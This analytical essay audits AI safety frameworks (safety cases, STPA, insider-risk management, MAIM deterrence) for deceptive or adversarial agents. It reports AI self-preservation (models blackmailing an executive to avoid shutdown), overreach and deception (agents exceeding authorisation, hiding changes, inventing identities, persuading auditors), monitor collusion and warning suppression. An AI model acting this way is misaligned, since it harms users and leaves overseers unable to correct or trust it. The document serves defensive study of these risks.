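Existing work on AI safety cases partly answers the objection that a safety case justifies only a single decision. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that they focus on deployment, but say developers could adapt their framework to decisions about whether to continue training. They also recommend that regulators keep monitoring a safety case after deployment and revoke it quickly if new evidence undermines it. Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss maintaining a case through a system's life. Hilton and colleagues, at the AI Security Institute, discuss steps during development and suggest separate cases for stages such as pretraining, when a model learns from a huge body of text.

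Feakins and colleagues acknowledge most of this but think it too brief, and they object that separate cases for each stage would hide how the stages affect one another. The objection seems too strong. A developer needs some argument for starting training before there is any model to test, and it can link the arguments for different stages afterwards. As people who write AI safety cases point out, nothing prevents them from adding maintenance, but their critics are right that most of the detailed examples so far don't include much of it.

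Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrusted AI systems, objects to safety cases for a different reason: he thinks they have bad effects on how people reason. Someone whose job is to write a safety case knows from the start that it should conclude the system is safe. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), he argues that developers should compile and publish the evidence about risk instead of arguing that their systems are safe.

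Feakins and colleagues think that this mostly repeats their own criticism, because a proper safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development. But maintaining a case wouldn't remove the pressure that worries Greenblatt, and could add to it. When a system changes, the person who maintains its safety case has to either argue that 3,000 old trials still count or tell a manager that the company must stop using the system until it has new ones. A risk report could record the same change without anyone having to defend a conclusion. The manager would still have to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and that decision needs some kind of argument.

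### Safety cases that update

Engineers have proposed ways to revise a safety case as its system changes. In 2015, Denney, Pai and Habli described *dynamic safety cases*, which link claims in the argument to measurements from the system in use and include rules for what should happen when a measurement moves outside its expected range. Cârlan and colleagues adapted the idea in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), proposing a partly automated system that checks whether a case still holds and prompts people to revise it.

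For the company's coding system, the claim about hidden flaws would depend on a particular model version, a fixed list of tools and a limit on the size of the system's notes. If the system wrote itself a new tool, the 3,000 trials would no longer support the claim, and the company would send every change to a human reviewer until it had repeated them.

This works only if the company can gather evidence faster than the system changes. If the trials take two days and the system changes once a week, the claim has support for five days out of seven. If the system changes every day, the claim never has support, and the company must slow the changes or stop making the claim. The measurements also have to come from something the system can't alter, because otherwise a change to the system could also alter the measurements that would reveal it.

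People also need time to understand the system. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that a safety case may no longer show that anyone has that understanding. Writing a good safety case used to require it, but decision makers now work under greater time pressure, and AI can produce documents that look coherent without it. If an AI system updates the case automatically, every detail could be current and the manager who signs it could still understand little of it.

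They propose that the decision maker should have to show that he or she can explain the argument, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. They applied the method to a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent. One of the challenges they consider to a claim is that the agent's capabilities may grow during the period the claim covers. The method led them to change the system and the safety case as well as describe them, but they haven't yet tried their proposed tests of understanding on real decision makers. If such tests work, they will make each update take longer. A manager who needs a week to understand a revised case can't responsibly approve a system that changes every day, even if the trials take only half an hour.

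## Choosing to repair, restrict or abandon a framework

By this stage of the audit, the company knows that several assumptions behind its two-signature rule are false for copies of an AI model. It still has to decide what to do about each one.

Users *repair* a framework by replacing the failed assumption with one that holds for the AI system, or by changing the system until the original assumption holds. They then have to derive the conclusion again, because it may not follow from a new assumption. They *restrict* a framework by keeping the assumption and using the framework only where it is true. They *abandon* a framework when they stop drawing a particular conclusion from it.

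An auditor can choose a verdict by asking four questions in order:

1. Does the wanted conclusion survive without the assumption? If so, keep the framework and drop the assumption.
2. Can design make the assumption true? If so, change the system or its surroundings.
3. Will a weaker assumption do, one that holds and still supports a useful conclusion? If so, rebuild the argument on it.
4. Can someone draw a boundary around the cases where the assumption holds, and notice when a case falls outside? If so, restrict the framework to those cases.

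If the answer to all four questions is no, the auditor should abandon the inference. The questions are ordered from the smallest sacrifice to the largest. A change in design can preserve the whole conclusion, a weaker assumption usually gives a weaker conclusion, and a boundary excludes some cases altogether. A company might reasonably depart from this order and accept a weaker conclusion if the change in design would cost too much.

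| What the company wants to conclude | Assumption that fails | What it can do | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second check catches some ordinary mistakes | Reviewers earn a salary | Nothing, because the argument doesn't use salaries | Keep |
| A rejected change stays out | Authors treat a rejection as final | Block resubmission until a person has looked | Repair |
| Two reviewers seldom miss the same mistake | Their errors are independent | Measure the correlation and recalculate | Repair |
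| A bad change does little lasting harm | Somebody can notice it and undo it | Let models approve only changes that can't affect backups or alarms | Restrict |
| Two approvals rule out a deliberate back door | The reviewers don't share a willingness to hide one | Nothing that the company can verify | Abandon |

The verdict on a framework therefore depends on what it is used for. Whether the two-signature rule "works for AI" depends on what people want from it. The same is true of larger frameworks. Adversarial risk analysis repairs probabilistic risk analysis for attackers who choose their targets, while principal-agent theory is best restricted to agents whose results the principal can judge.

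Repairs add their own assumptions. In the earlier example, a writer that could submit 20 versions of a flawed change had a 64% chance of getting one past a reviewer that catches 95% of attempts. Blocking resubmission cuts this to 5%, but only if the software recognises a resubmission. A writer could split the rejected change into three and submit the parts under new names. The auditor has to add the repair's assumption to the list and test it like the rest.

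An abandoned framework can still supply vocabulary and case histories. Banks' records of frauds in which two signatories colluded could suggest where to look for a back door, even though the banks' confidence in two signatures doesn't carry over. The vocabulary needs some care, because if the company keeps calling the reviewing copy an "independent reviewer", readers of its reports will probably draw the conclusion that the auditor has just abandoned.

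### Signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions

When a framework is restricted to the cases where its assumptions hold, someone must keep checking which cases those are. The later steps of Assumption-Based Planning, the RAND method for finding a plan's hidden assumptions, help with this. Dewar and colleagues define a *signpost* as an event or threshold that clearly shows that an assumption is becoming more or less vulnerable. A *shaping action* is an attempt to control whether the assumption fails, usually by protecting it. A *hedging action* prepares the organisation in case the assumption fails anyway. For example, people planning a picnic can't stop the rain, but they can hedge by clearing a space indoors beforehand.

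Their best example is the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, which was considering a multibillion-dollar platform to extract gas from the North Atlantic. The investment assumed that gas prices would stay high. An informal European agreement limited the Soviet share of the market to 35%, and Shell's planners worried that better relations with Moscow would end it. Their signposts were people who might lead Soviet reform, including Mikhail Gorbachev. Shell hedged by working to make the platform cheaper and by not buying other oil companies at high prices. When oil prices fell, it could buy reserves for half their price six months earlier.

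Planners can't take every such action at once. Dewar and colleagues ask how soon the assumption could fail, how well anyone could see the failure coming, and how long the action would take to have an effect. An action can wait if there will be enough warning, or if it works quickly once the assumption has failed. Suppose the company's AI supplier gives two weeks' notice of a new model, and training engineers to take over its reviews takes three months. The company should train them now, but it can wait to switch off automatic approvals because that takes only a minute.

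Dewar and colleagues also warn that a signpost must not be "the product of a deliberate attempt to mislead", such as an enemy's false messages or a bank robber's unloaded gun. They prefer signposts that are hard to misrepresent, such as the deployment of United Nations troops to a conflict. An adversarial AI system may itself produce the readings that people use to monitor it.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that an assumption has failed. A signpost gives a warning 90% of the time if the assumption has failed and 5% of the time if it hasn't. When there is no warning, the chance of failure drops to about 1.2%. But if the system can suppress most warnings, so that only 10% of failures produce one, the chance drops only to about 9.5%. The manager can't tell from the lack of a warning whether the system is suppressing warnings.

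The company should therefore prefer signposts that the system can't alter, such as the release of a new model version or the bank's own record of payments. Where it has none, it can let permission expire. For example, the models' right to approve changes might lapse every 30 days, and whenever their version changes, unless people renew it on fresh evidence. Hedging also becomes more important, because a trained engineer is useful even if no warning comes. If the company has no such signpost and can't limit the damage in any other way, it can't watch the boundary, and the answer to the fourth question is no.

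### Repairing a method of hazard analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a promising framework to repair because it doesn't assume that accidents begin with a broken part. Engineers in aviation, car making, rail and defence use it to analyse safety as a control problem. A controller, which can be a person, a team or a program, sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller also has a *process model*, which is its picture of the process. A command can be dangerous even when every part works as designed, because the process model is out of date or two controllers have conflicting goals.

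Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to an AI agent that runs experiments inside an AI company. The agent can read secret code and browse the web, and nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. The analysis has four stages:

1. Identify the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Mylius concentrates on the theft of intellectual property, and on the hazard that the agent sends sensitive data outside the company.
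2. Draw the control structure, which shows who can command what and what feedback comes back. It includes the agent, a weaker AI monitor that the company trusts, a second copy of the agent that also acts as a monitor, a human auditor and the team that can shut everything down.
3. Find the unsafe control actions. For each command, the analyst asks how it could cause a hazard if the controller didn't give it, gave it, gave it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or kept it up for the wrong length of time.
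4. Write loss scenarios, which explain why each unsafe action might happen.

For example, one command is to shut the agent down. The team might fail to give it during a theft, give it when there was no theft, give it too late, or leave the agent off for too long. In Mylius's scenario for a late shutdown, the team detects an attempted theft but delays because the company wants its research finished and security staff lack the authority to overrule research managers. No component has failed in this scenario, and the agent needn't be clever. In another scenario, a command to erase the agent's memory doesn't fully work, and nobody checks whether it did.

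Mylius demonstrates the method only on paper, with four unsafe actions chosen as illustrations, and does not analyse a real deployment. Mylius also grants that other systematic methods might find the same problems. In practice, the more relevant comparison may be with what AI companies already do. According to Mylius, their published safety frameworks mention workshops and expert discussions but describe no systematic way of finding hazards.

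Mylius cites a pilot at Google, described by Falzone and Thomas in 2021, as evidence that the method is worth the effort. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and an earlier analysis would probably have let Google prevent at least four major incidents. But the pilot concerned the reliability of Google's services, not AI, and the number of preventable incidents is a judgement made in hindsight. Those services also don't deliberately hide faults from the engineers examining them, as an advanced AI might.

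That difference shows which assumption needs repair. In an ordinary plant, feedback can be missing, late or wrong, but a pipe has no model of the engineer and can't deliberately mislead them. Mylius's agent may have a model of its auditor, and in one scenario it persuades the auditor to approve malicious code. One of the causes Mylius lists is the false assumption that the agent would not try to influence the auditor. STPA therefore has a place to record deception, but the questions in its third stage are about commands, so an analyst may miss deceptive feedback unless they happen to think of it.

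A repaired version for deceptive systems would need at least four additions:

- The analyst treats each report from the agent as an action by the agent, and asks what would happen if it withheld the report, falsified it, delayed it or stopped reporting too soon.
- The analyst writes down what the agent may know about its monitors, its auditor and the timing of memory resets.
- Every decision that matters for safety gets at least one source of feedback that the agent can't alter.
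- When ranking scenarios, the analyst assumes that the agent will use the easiest one still open, and ranks them again after each fix.

If the agent can build tools or start other agents, someone also has to redraw the control structure whenever it does, which lengthens an already long analysis. Two dozen commands produce 96 questions in the third stage, before anyone considers the agent's reports. Mylius responds to the objection that the analysis takes too much work by suggesting that analysts start with the losses that matter most.

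None of these additions closes a capability gap, because people can write down only the scenarios they can think of. Mylius expects language models to take over more of the analysis, since the method divides it into small, well-defined tasks. That could save experts a lot of time, but a copy of the agent shouldn't be the only one to list the ways the agent might escape control. The repaired method supports the conclusion that the company has examined every command and report in its diagram and dealt with the problems it found. It doesn't rule out other problems or give a probability of failure.

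### Restricting software safeguards when a model controls a body

Developers of software agents rely on a few safeguards so routine that they seldom list them as assumptions. They can run an agent in a *sandbox*, a sealed copy of the environment it will work in. Because that environment consists of data, the copy can match the original exactly. Developers can also rehearse an action before allowing it, restore an earlier version if it goes wrong, and test a new model offline on records of past work.

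Some AI safety researchers argued in 2026 that these guarantees become estimates when the model controls a physical body. Engineers can simulate a warehouse, but the simulation won't include every wet patch on the floor. A robot's log records what its sensors reported, which may be wrong, and a safety filter relies on the same readings. Restoring a backup also can't undo physical damage such as a broken wrist.

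Stopping can also be dangerous. A software agent that does nothing is usually safe, but a drone that switches off its motors falls, and a robot that freezes while holding a hot pan can still burn someone. Human approval may also come too late, because a falling load can hit the ground before a supervisor has read the request.

Suppose a robot completes 3,000 simulated shifts without an accident. By the rule of three, the developer can be 95% confident that it has an accident in fewer than one simulated shift in 1,000. But suppose one real shift in 100 includes something the simulator can't reproduce, and nobody knows how the robot would behave then. In the worst case, it has an accident on every such shift, and the upper bound on its accident rate in real shifts is 0.99 × 0.1% + 1%, or about one in 91. No number of accident-free simulated shifts could bring this bound below one in 100. To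 do better, the developer has to improve the simulator or collect evidence from real shifts.

The argument is convincing about robots but overstates how easily people can contain and undo what software does. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposedly isolated from one another, and no company can take back an email that a customer has read. The boundary should therefore separate actions that people can contain and undo from those they can't, whether or not a robot is involved. This could put a robot arm that sorts foam blocks inside a locked cage on the safe side and a program that sends irrevocable payments on the other.

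For a warehouse robot, the company can still use a sandbox to test the software that plans its day, since a bad plan does no harm until the robot moves. It can rely on rollback for mistakes such as putting a box on the wrong shelf. It shouldn't treat sandbox tests or rollback as evidence that the robot is safe to carry heavy loads near people. Signposts could include a new building, a new kind of load, or more near misses than the simulator predicted. The company could count near misses with fixed cameras rather than the robot's own log. It could also shape the workplace so that stopping the robot is nearly always safe, and hedge by using motors too weak to crush anyone.

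If simulated results reliably predicted accidents on real robots, engineers could depend on them for more tasks. They would have to show that reliability separately for each kind of task, because a simulator that accurately models driving along an aisle can still be poor at predicting how a stack of wet cardboard will collapse.

### Three verdicts on deterrence between AI powers

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence for governments competing to build superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task. Each government would threaten to sabotage any rival project that came too close to succeeding. They named this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The controlled system here is a rival government. Some critics would repair the framework, some would restrict it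 and others would abandon it.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists seven conditions for deterrence. The rival must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing a red line, and the deterring state must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly. The rival must believe that the deterring state is both able and willing to act. The threatened penalty must outweigh what the rival could gain, and the rival must respond to incentives.

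MIRI considers the red line the weakest part of the framework. Hendrycks has suggested drawing it at fully automated AI research, but companies approach that point gradually. As Claude came to lead more of Anthropic's research during 2026, it would have been hard to say on which day a foreign government should act. MIRI also doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a project, since developers can restart training from a saved copy of the model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed equipment in its target's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected.

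Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that the threat of mere delay doesn't deter a rival from racing. Suppose the rival's AI programme is worth 10, and winning the race is worth 100. The rival loses the 10 whether it gives up or races and is successfully sabotaged, so it does better by racing, however small its chance of winning. To deter a rival that expects to win half the time, the other side would have to add a punishment of more than 110. This would probably mean attacking things other than AI projects, which MIRI considers much more likely to lead to war.

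Asking the rival to give up less also helps. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) similarly recommends tying threats to especially risky methods so that rivals choose safer ones. Suppose the rival has to give up only fully automated research, a loss of 2, and can keep the rest of its programme. Sabotage alone then deters it only if its chance of winning is below about 7%, so sabotage still has to work about 93% of the time.

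MIRI concludes that the framework should be repaired with earlier red lines that outsiders can see, such as making advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centres. This would delay some of the benefits of AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also treats the failed conditions as changeable, because governments could increase both their visibility into rival projects and their ability to sabotage them.

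AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) complicates this repair. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that cost much less and needed much less hardware than leading American models. A government that counted only chips and data centres could miss a similar advance, or mistake a rival's new cloud service for a race to superintelligence and attack it. The critique recommends also tracking algorithms, model designs, data methods, talent and energy. But an algorithm is much harder to see from abroad than a data centre, and a government that fears sabotage has a strong incentive to make its programme look less advanced than it is, so the better indicators of progress are also easier to fake.

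Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many critics test the wrong assumptions. Nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation, so each side needs weapons that would survive a first strike. MAIM instead relies on stopping a project before it succeeds, which requires neither surviving weapons nor proof of who carried out the sabotage. They are right that an assumption of the nuclear framework can fail without affecting the newer one. But rivals must detect a project early enough to stop it, and for this Hendrycks and Khoja rely on projections that automated research would need months or years to produce superintelligence.

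They also argue that MAIM would be useful even if it didn't stop a determined rival, because threats would slow the rival and reveal its intentions. That may be true, but it is a weaker claim than that MAIM deters rivals. They hope the arrangement will last "for some years", until governments can verify agreements. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise expects any such regime to be temporary, and adds that it works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it.

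*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* rejects the framework outright. It argues that MAIM doesn't lead to a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. Two proposals from RAND researchers replace the threat to sabotage a rival's research. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, suggests mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to make the AI industry harder to disrupt, and draw on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War.

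Separating the conclusions removes some of this disagreement. The prediction that governments will be tempted to sabotage dangerous rival projects doesn't depend on an equilibrium or on surviving weapons, so it passes the first question. The claim that threats will stop a determined rival needs repair, and MIRI's earlier red lines are the most promising attempt, although DeepSeek shows how they could fail. The claim that sabotage threats could keep the peace for decades, as nuclear weapons arguably have, has little remaining support, and even Hendrycks and Khoja don't make it.

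### Weighing the two errors

An auditor can err by discarding a framework that would have helped or by trusting one that fails. Let p be the chance that the framework fails for the use in question, B the benefit lost by discarding one that works, and L the loss from trusting one that fails. Trusting the framework is better when p × L is less than (1 − p) × B, that is, when p is below B/(B + L).

The loss depends heavily on how long a failure goes unnoticed. Suppose B is 10 and a failing framework loses the company 2 a month until somebody notices. If that takes one month, the framework is worth using unless the chance of failure exceeds 83%. If it takes two years, the limit is 17%. A company with good signposts can therefore use a fairly doubtful framework, but it needs much stronger evidence for a framework whose failure it would not notice. If the first failure could be impossible to correct,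 L may be so large that no available evidence could bring p below the limit.

The benefit of abandoning a framework depends on what people would do instead. *Against racing to AGI* points out that both a deterrence regime and an unrestrained race raise the risk of escalation, so the faults of deterrence don't by themselves make a race safer. The same goes for hazard analysis. An AI company that rejects STPA because it can miss a deceptive agent, and goes back to workshops, will probably miss that agent too, along with the delayed shutdown and the faulty memory reset.

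A company can also abandon an inference about a safeguard without removing the safeguard. In the earlier example with 100 flawed changes a year, the second copy of the reviewer catches about half of the ten that the first would miss. Removing it because its errors aren't independent of the first's would let in about five more ordinary flaws a year and do nothing to stop a back door. The company should keep the second reviewer and delete the claim in its safety case that two approvals rule out sabotage.

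## A complete audit: treating AI agents as insider threats

When a company gives an AI agent an account, a password and access to its payment software, it treats the agent much like a new employee. Employees sometimes misuse such access, and the field that tries to prevent this is called *insider-risk management*. AI companies have begun to borrow from it. In June 2026 Google DeepMind published a plan that treats its own AI agents as potential rogue insiders. Rohin Shah, who leads the company's safety and alignment team, said that the plan borrows a lot from methods for dealing with malicious employees, but that "AI is systematically different from humans" (Kahn, 2026, *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI*). An auditor needs to know which differences matter.

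### How organisations manage human insiders

Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer (2025), in *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, define a human insider as a person who abuses an organisation's trust in a way that could do harm. They point out that the definition also covers AI if "entity" replaces "person". Martin used to run the British government's centre for protecting national infrastructure, and Mercer is a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute.

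Official definitions of an insider vary. Until 2023, Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) defined an insider as someone who exploits legitimate access for unauthorised purposes, or intends to. Its definition now includes anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to or knowledge of an organisation's resources. Martin and Mercer observe in their preprint *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) that the old definition covered a small minority and the new one covers everyone. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), Pistillo, Stix and colleagues quote an American definition of insider risk under which insiders can do harm "wittingly or unwittingly". An auditor of AI agents should use the broad definitions, because it is often unclear what an agent intended.

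Organisations use five main kinds of measure:

- Vetting takes place before anyone grants access. Employers check identity documents, criminal records, education and work history, and sometimes debts and associates. Some also assess personality, because narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism go with a slightly higher risk.
- Access limits give people only what their jobs require. In practice, employees who change jobs often keep their old permissions.
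- Monitoring combines software that flags unusual activity with confidential channels through which colleagues can report concerns.
- Deterrence makes would-be insiders expect to be caught.
- Aftercare means continuing to check on people once they have joined, and trying to reach those who seem to be heading towards a harmful act. Most known insiders turned harmful only after they joined.

In Barrett and colleagues' summary of the NPSA's guidance, harmful behaviour requires capability, opportunity and motivation. Employers can do little about capability, because they hire people for it. Access limits reduce opportunity, while vetting, deterrence and aftercare mostly address motivation. Monitoring is for the cases where these measures fail. A company that borrows the framework wants to conclude that an AI agent subject to these five measures is unlikely to cause a serious loss before somebody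 stops it.

Martin and Mercer admit that many of these methods have only limited evidence behind them, even when used on people. They call personnel security "immature and somewhat neglected" compared with cyber security, and say that its practitioners still struggle to find reliable warning signs. Capable insiders hide what they do, so an organisation that has never caught one can't conclude that it has none. Graves (2026) recalls in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* that Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow from inside the FBI for more than two decades. The FBI caught him only after getting evidence from a Russian source. Aldrich Ames passed polygraph tests at the CIA while living far beyond his visible means.

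The two cases don't show that the methods are useless, because both are famous failures and thefts that vetting prevented rarely become known. But even if every assumption held for AI agents, a company would have no more assurance about its agents than it has about its staff, and nobody has measured that level of assurance.

### Ten assumptions about insiders

Martin and Mercer list many differences between people and AI systems, some of which don't affect the conclusion. For example, a human brain runs on about 20 watts and a data centre needs far more, but a more efficient agent would be no easier to catch. The negation test removes such differences by keeping an assumption only if one of the five measures would work less well, or differently, if the assumption were false. At least ten assumptions pass this test.

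The first assumption is that harmful insiders are rare, which lets investigators take suspects one at a time and rely on everyone else for help. Suppose each of 1,000 employees independently has a 1% chance of being willing to steal. The company should expect about ten thieves and will almost certainly have between 2 and 20. Now suppose it runs 1,000 copies of one model, which has a 1% chance of being willing to steal. The expected number is still ten, but the company will have either none or 1,000. A team sized to investigate ten cases would therefore have either no cases or far more than it could handle. In practice, copies can behave differently from one another, but about 700 of 1,200 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

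The framework also assumes that insiders act alone, so their colleagues will report them. Martin and Mercer suggest that models from different vendors could check one another's work in the same way. In Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026), the computer scientist Dawn Song warns that oversight fails if a monitoring model protects its peer by not flagging failures.

Deterrence works on insiders who fear dismissal or prosecution. An agent has no career to lose, and Martin and Mercer think it unclear whether anyone can meaningfully hold an AI system accountable. They would aim deterrence at outsiders who might plant or manipulate an agent, which seems sensible because those outsiders are people who can fear punishment.

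Monitoring relies on insiders working at human speed. *AI agents are an insider-risk problem, not a perimeter-security one* (2026), an article by the software vendor WorkOS, cites research in which organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident. An employee who copies one secret file a day would have 67 files by then, but an agent that copies one a second would have that many in just over a minute.

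Stopping an agent quickly doesn't always help. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that took the word "continue" as permission to install software. The lead researcher noticed and stopped it about 12 minutes into the incident. A second agent with an oversight role later found and removed one unauthorised package, but a further review found 107 unauthorised folders and a corrupted registry that no longer listed 17 of the original add-ons. It took days to establish the full damage.

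A security clearance belongs to a named person, whose identity doesn't change, but an AI agent can keep its account while its developer replaces the model behind it. Barrett and colleagues deal with this in their safety case for a fictional robotics company by defining the coding agent as a combination of model version, surrounding software and permissions. If any of these changes, the agent can only propose code until the company retests it.

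Outsiders may not know whose agent they are dealing with. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) gives the example of a misconfigured agent that sends another firm millions of queries an hour. The firm can see the traffic but can't identify the account behind it. Verified credentials would help, but SC Media's *The next insider threat doesn't have a pulse* points out that an agent with perfect credentials can still behave badly.

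Employers usually set access by role, so that a receptionist can't do what a systems administrator can. John Flynn, DeepMind's head of security, told Kahn that one agent may do the tasks of many roles, and that it can be unclear whom the agent is working for.

One assumption that fails in the company's favour is that employers can't look inside an insider's head and must rely on interviews and behaviour. Graves notes that developers can pause a model, copy it, test it at scale and partly translate its internal activity into words. In one case, Anthropic's translation tool indicated that a model that had cheated on a training task was internally considering how to avoid detection. These translations are imperfect, but investigators of human insiders have no comparable tool.

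The table gives a verdict on each assumption for a company whose agents write and review payment software.

| Assumption about insiders | What it supports | What threatens it | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They are rare | Investigating suspects one at a time | Adversarial copies that share a disposition | About 700 of 1,200 agents joined one attack | Abandon for copies of one model |
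| They act separately | Relying on colleagues to report them | Adversarial systems | The same agents exchanged messages and files | Repair: separate the agents from their checkers, and measure what the checkers miss together |
| They fear dismissal or prosecution | Deterrence | Adversarial systems, though it fails without them too | Models facing shutdown in a staged test resorted to blackmail | Restrict to the people who run or manipulate agents |
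| Their motives are familiar | Looking for debts and grievances | Adversarial systems | Most events that one developer flagged were misreadings or overeagerness | Abandon the usual warning signs |
| Past conduct predicts future conduct | Vetting | Self-modifying and adversarial systems | Models that passed old tests still misbehaved elsewhere | Restrict to the same version on similar tasks |
| They act at human speed | Investigating after an alert | A capability gap | One agent's 12-minute incident took days to assess | Repair: require approval before actions that nobody can undo |
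| Their identity is stable | Attaching a clearance to a name | Self-modifying systems | A new model can take over an old account | Repair: tie clearance to version, software and permissions |
| Each has one role | Setting access by role | A capability gap | One agent can do many people's tasks | Repair: set access by task |
| Nobody can inspect their thoughts | Relying on interviews and behaviour | None, because its failure helps | Researchers can partly translate a model's internal activity | Repair: add inspection to the checks |
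| Harm need not be intended | Covering accidents as well as betrayals | None | Agents have done damage by misreading instructions | Keep |

The rows on motives and past conduct are the hardest to judge, because the evidence is substantial but points in different directions.

### Motives

Investigators who suspect an employee look for a motive. Graves lists money, ideology, coercion and ego, and says AI models don't betray anyone for these. But models might still do harm deliberately for some other reason. The best-known evidence comes from experiments on *agentic misalignment* that Anthropic published in June 2025.

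In the main experiment, researchers gave Claude control of an email account at a fictional company. Emails in the account showed that an executive named Kyle planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. and that he was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic then tested 16 models from several developers in similar situations, and Graves reports that most showed some propensity to blackmail. VentureBeat reports blackmail rates of 65% to 96% for leading models. In other scenarios, models leaked defence blueprints or took actions that could have led to someone's death.

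The scenarios were highly artificial. According to Fortune (2025), the researchers said that leading models would normally refuse harmful requests, and that the tests limited the models' choices to force them to act in certain ways. The 96% rate therefore measures how often a model blackmails somebody when its choices are limited in this way. If one real task in a million put an agent in that situation, the same model would blackmail somebody about once in a million tasks. Nobody knows how often real tasks do this. As with other tests, a model may also have treated the story as fiction.

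Anthropic later blamed the behaviour on internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on preserving itself, according to heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*. If that is right, the model was acting out a familiar story about AI. Vetting officers don't look for a tendency like this in people, although it could do as much damage as a grudge.

Reports from real use are mostly less dramatic. DeepMind's monitoring system had analysed about a million coding tasks by June 2026. The company said that most flagged events came from agents that misunderstood their instructions or were too eager to reach the user's goal, rather than from adversarial intent. This is the closest thing to a sample of ordinary work, but it covers only coding tasks, and DeepMind was reporting on its own agents. A monitor also can't flag an agent that successfully hides what it is doing.

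*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) collected 44 real cases in which agents exceeded what users had authorised. From these cases and earlier research, it derived 14 situational triggers, 12 of which were ordinary pressures rather than malicious instructions. But the study selected cases in which both the user and the agent were benign, so it can't show that malice is rare.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* also covers 44 incidents, which METR chose because the agents deliberately acted against their users' wishes. Of these, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs. METR chose the most interesting cases from its own tests and took most of the rest from companies' public reports. Because of how the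 cases were selected, this collection overrepresents deception, while the other underrepresents it.

Some incidents don't fit either description. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 261 of 695 incidents as boundary violations. In one of these, a volunteer who maintained a software project rejected an agent's code because an AI had written it. The agent looked up information about him and published a post accusing him of discrimination. The study classifies this as overreach because the agent's task was only to contribute code, though it looks like revenge, which would be a familiar motive. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a gym-booking agent that cancelled another customer's reservation to move its user up the waiting list. The same paper reports that an agent in a British government test treated an unrelated software repository as part of its authorised target and invented false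 identities.

That last agent apparently misread its task and deceived people while carrying it out. Martin and Mercer expect human insiders who act covertly to be acting intentionally, because someone who hides an action usually knows that it is forbidden. An agent may instead hide an action because doing so helps it finish the job. Asking whether an incident was malice or overreach can therefore be misleading, and a company that rules out malice still can't assume that its agent will report honestly.

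*Scheming in the wild* (2026) explains why counting incidents won't easily settle the matter. An agent that deletes the wrong files may have forgotten an instruction or be pursuing a different goal. The study's classifier labels ambiguous cases as ordinary error, which probably makes scheming look rarer than it is. As models get better at following instructions, error becomes a less plausible explanation for some kinds of behaviour.

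The company should therefore look for situations that lead agents to go beyond their instructions, such as a blocked task, a vague order or a conflict between two goals, rather than for the usual motives. A good signpost would be a rise in the share of incidents in which an agent hides an action after showing that it understood the instruction against it.

### Past conduct

Employers check criminal records and references because they expect people's conduct to be fairly consistent. Past conduct is an imperfect guide even for people, since most known insiders had no harmful intentions when they joined. Intelligence agencies therefore repeat their checks on cleared officers, and Graves recommends doing the same for AI models.

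A good score on the blackmail tests does not guarantee that a model will behave well in situations far from its training. heise online reports Anthropic's claim that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has received full marks for agentic misalignment. But Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, from May 2026, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on artificial *honeypots*, staged situations that tempt a model to misbehave. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models.

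Anthropic achieved the same improvement on its honeypot tests with a much smaller set of training examples. These examples were about giving difficult advice, whereas in the honeypots the model itself faces an ethical dilemma and has to act. This second result is stronger evidence of good conduct in general, because the training looked much less like the test. The model also did better on an older version of a broader alignment assessment. So an auditor who sees two models with identical scores should ask how each developer obtained its score.

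In a follow-up to the 2025 experiments, Anthropic's researchers searched a wide range of simulated workplaces for new kinds of failure. They found agents altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a person who was acting as a proxy. Because the researchers again used simulations and were looking for problems, the results don't show how often agents do these things in real use. But a company that had vetted its agents only for blackmail would have missed all four behaviours.

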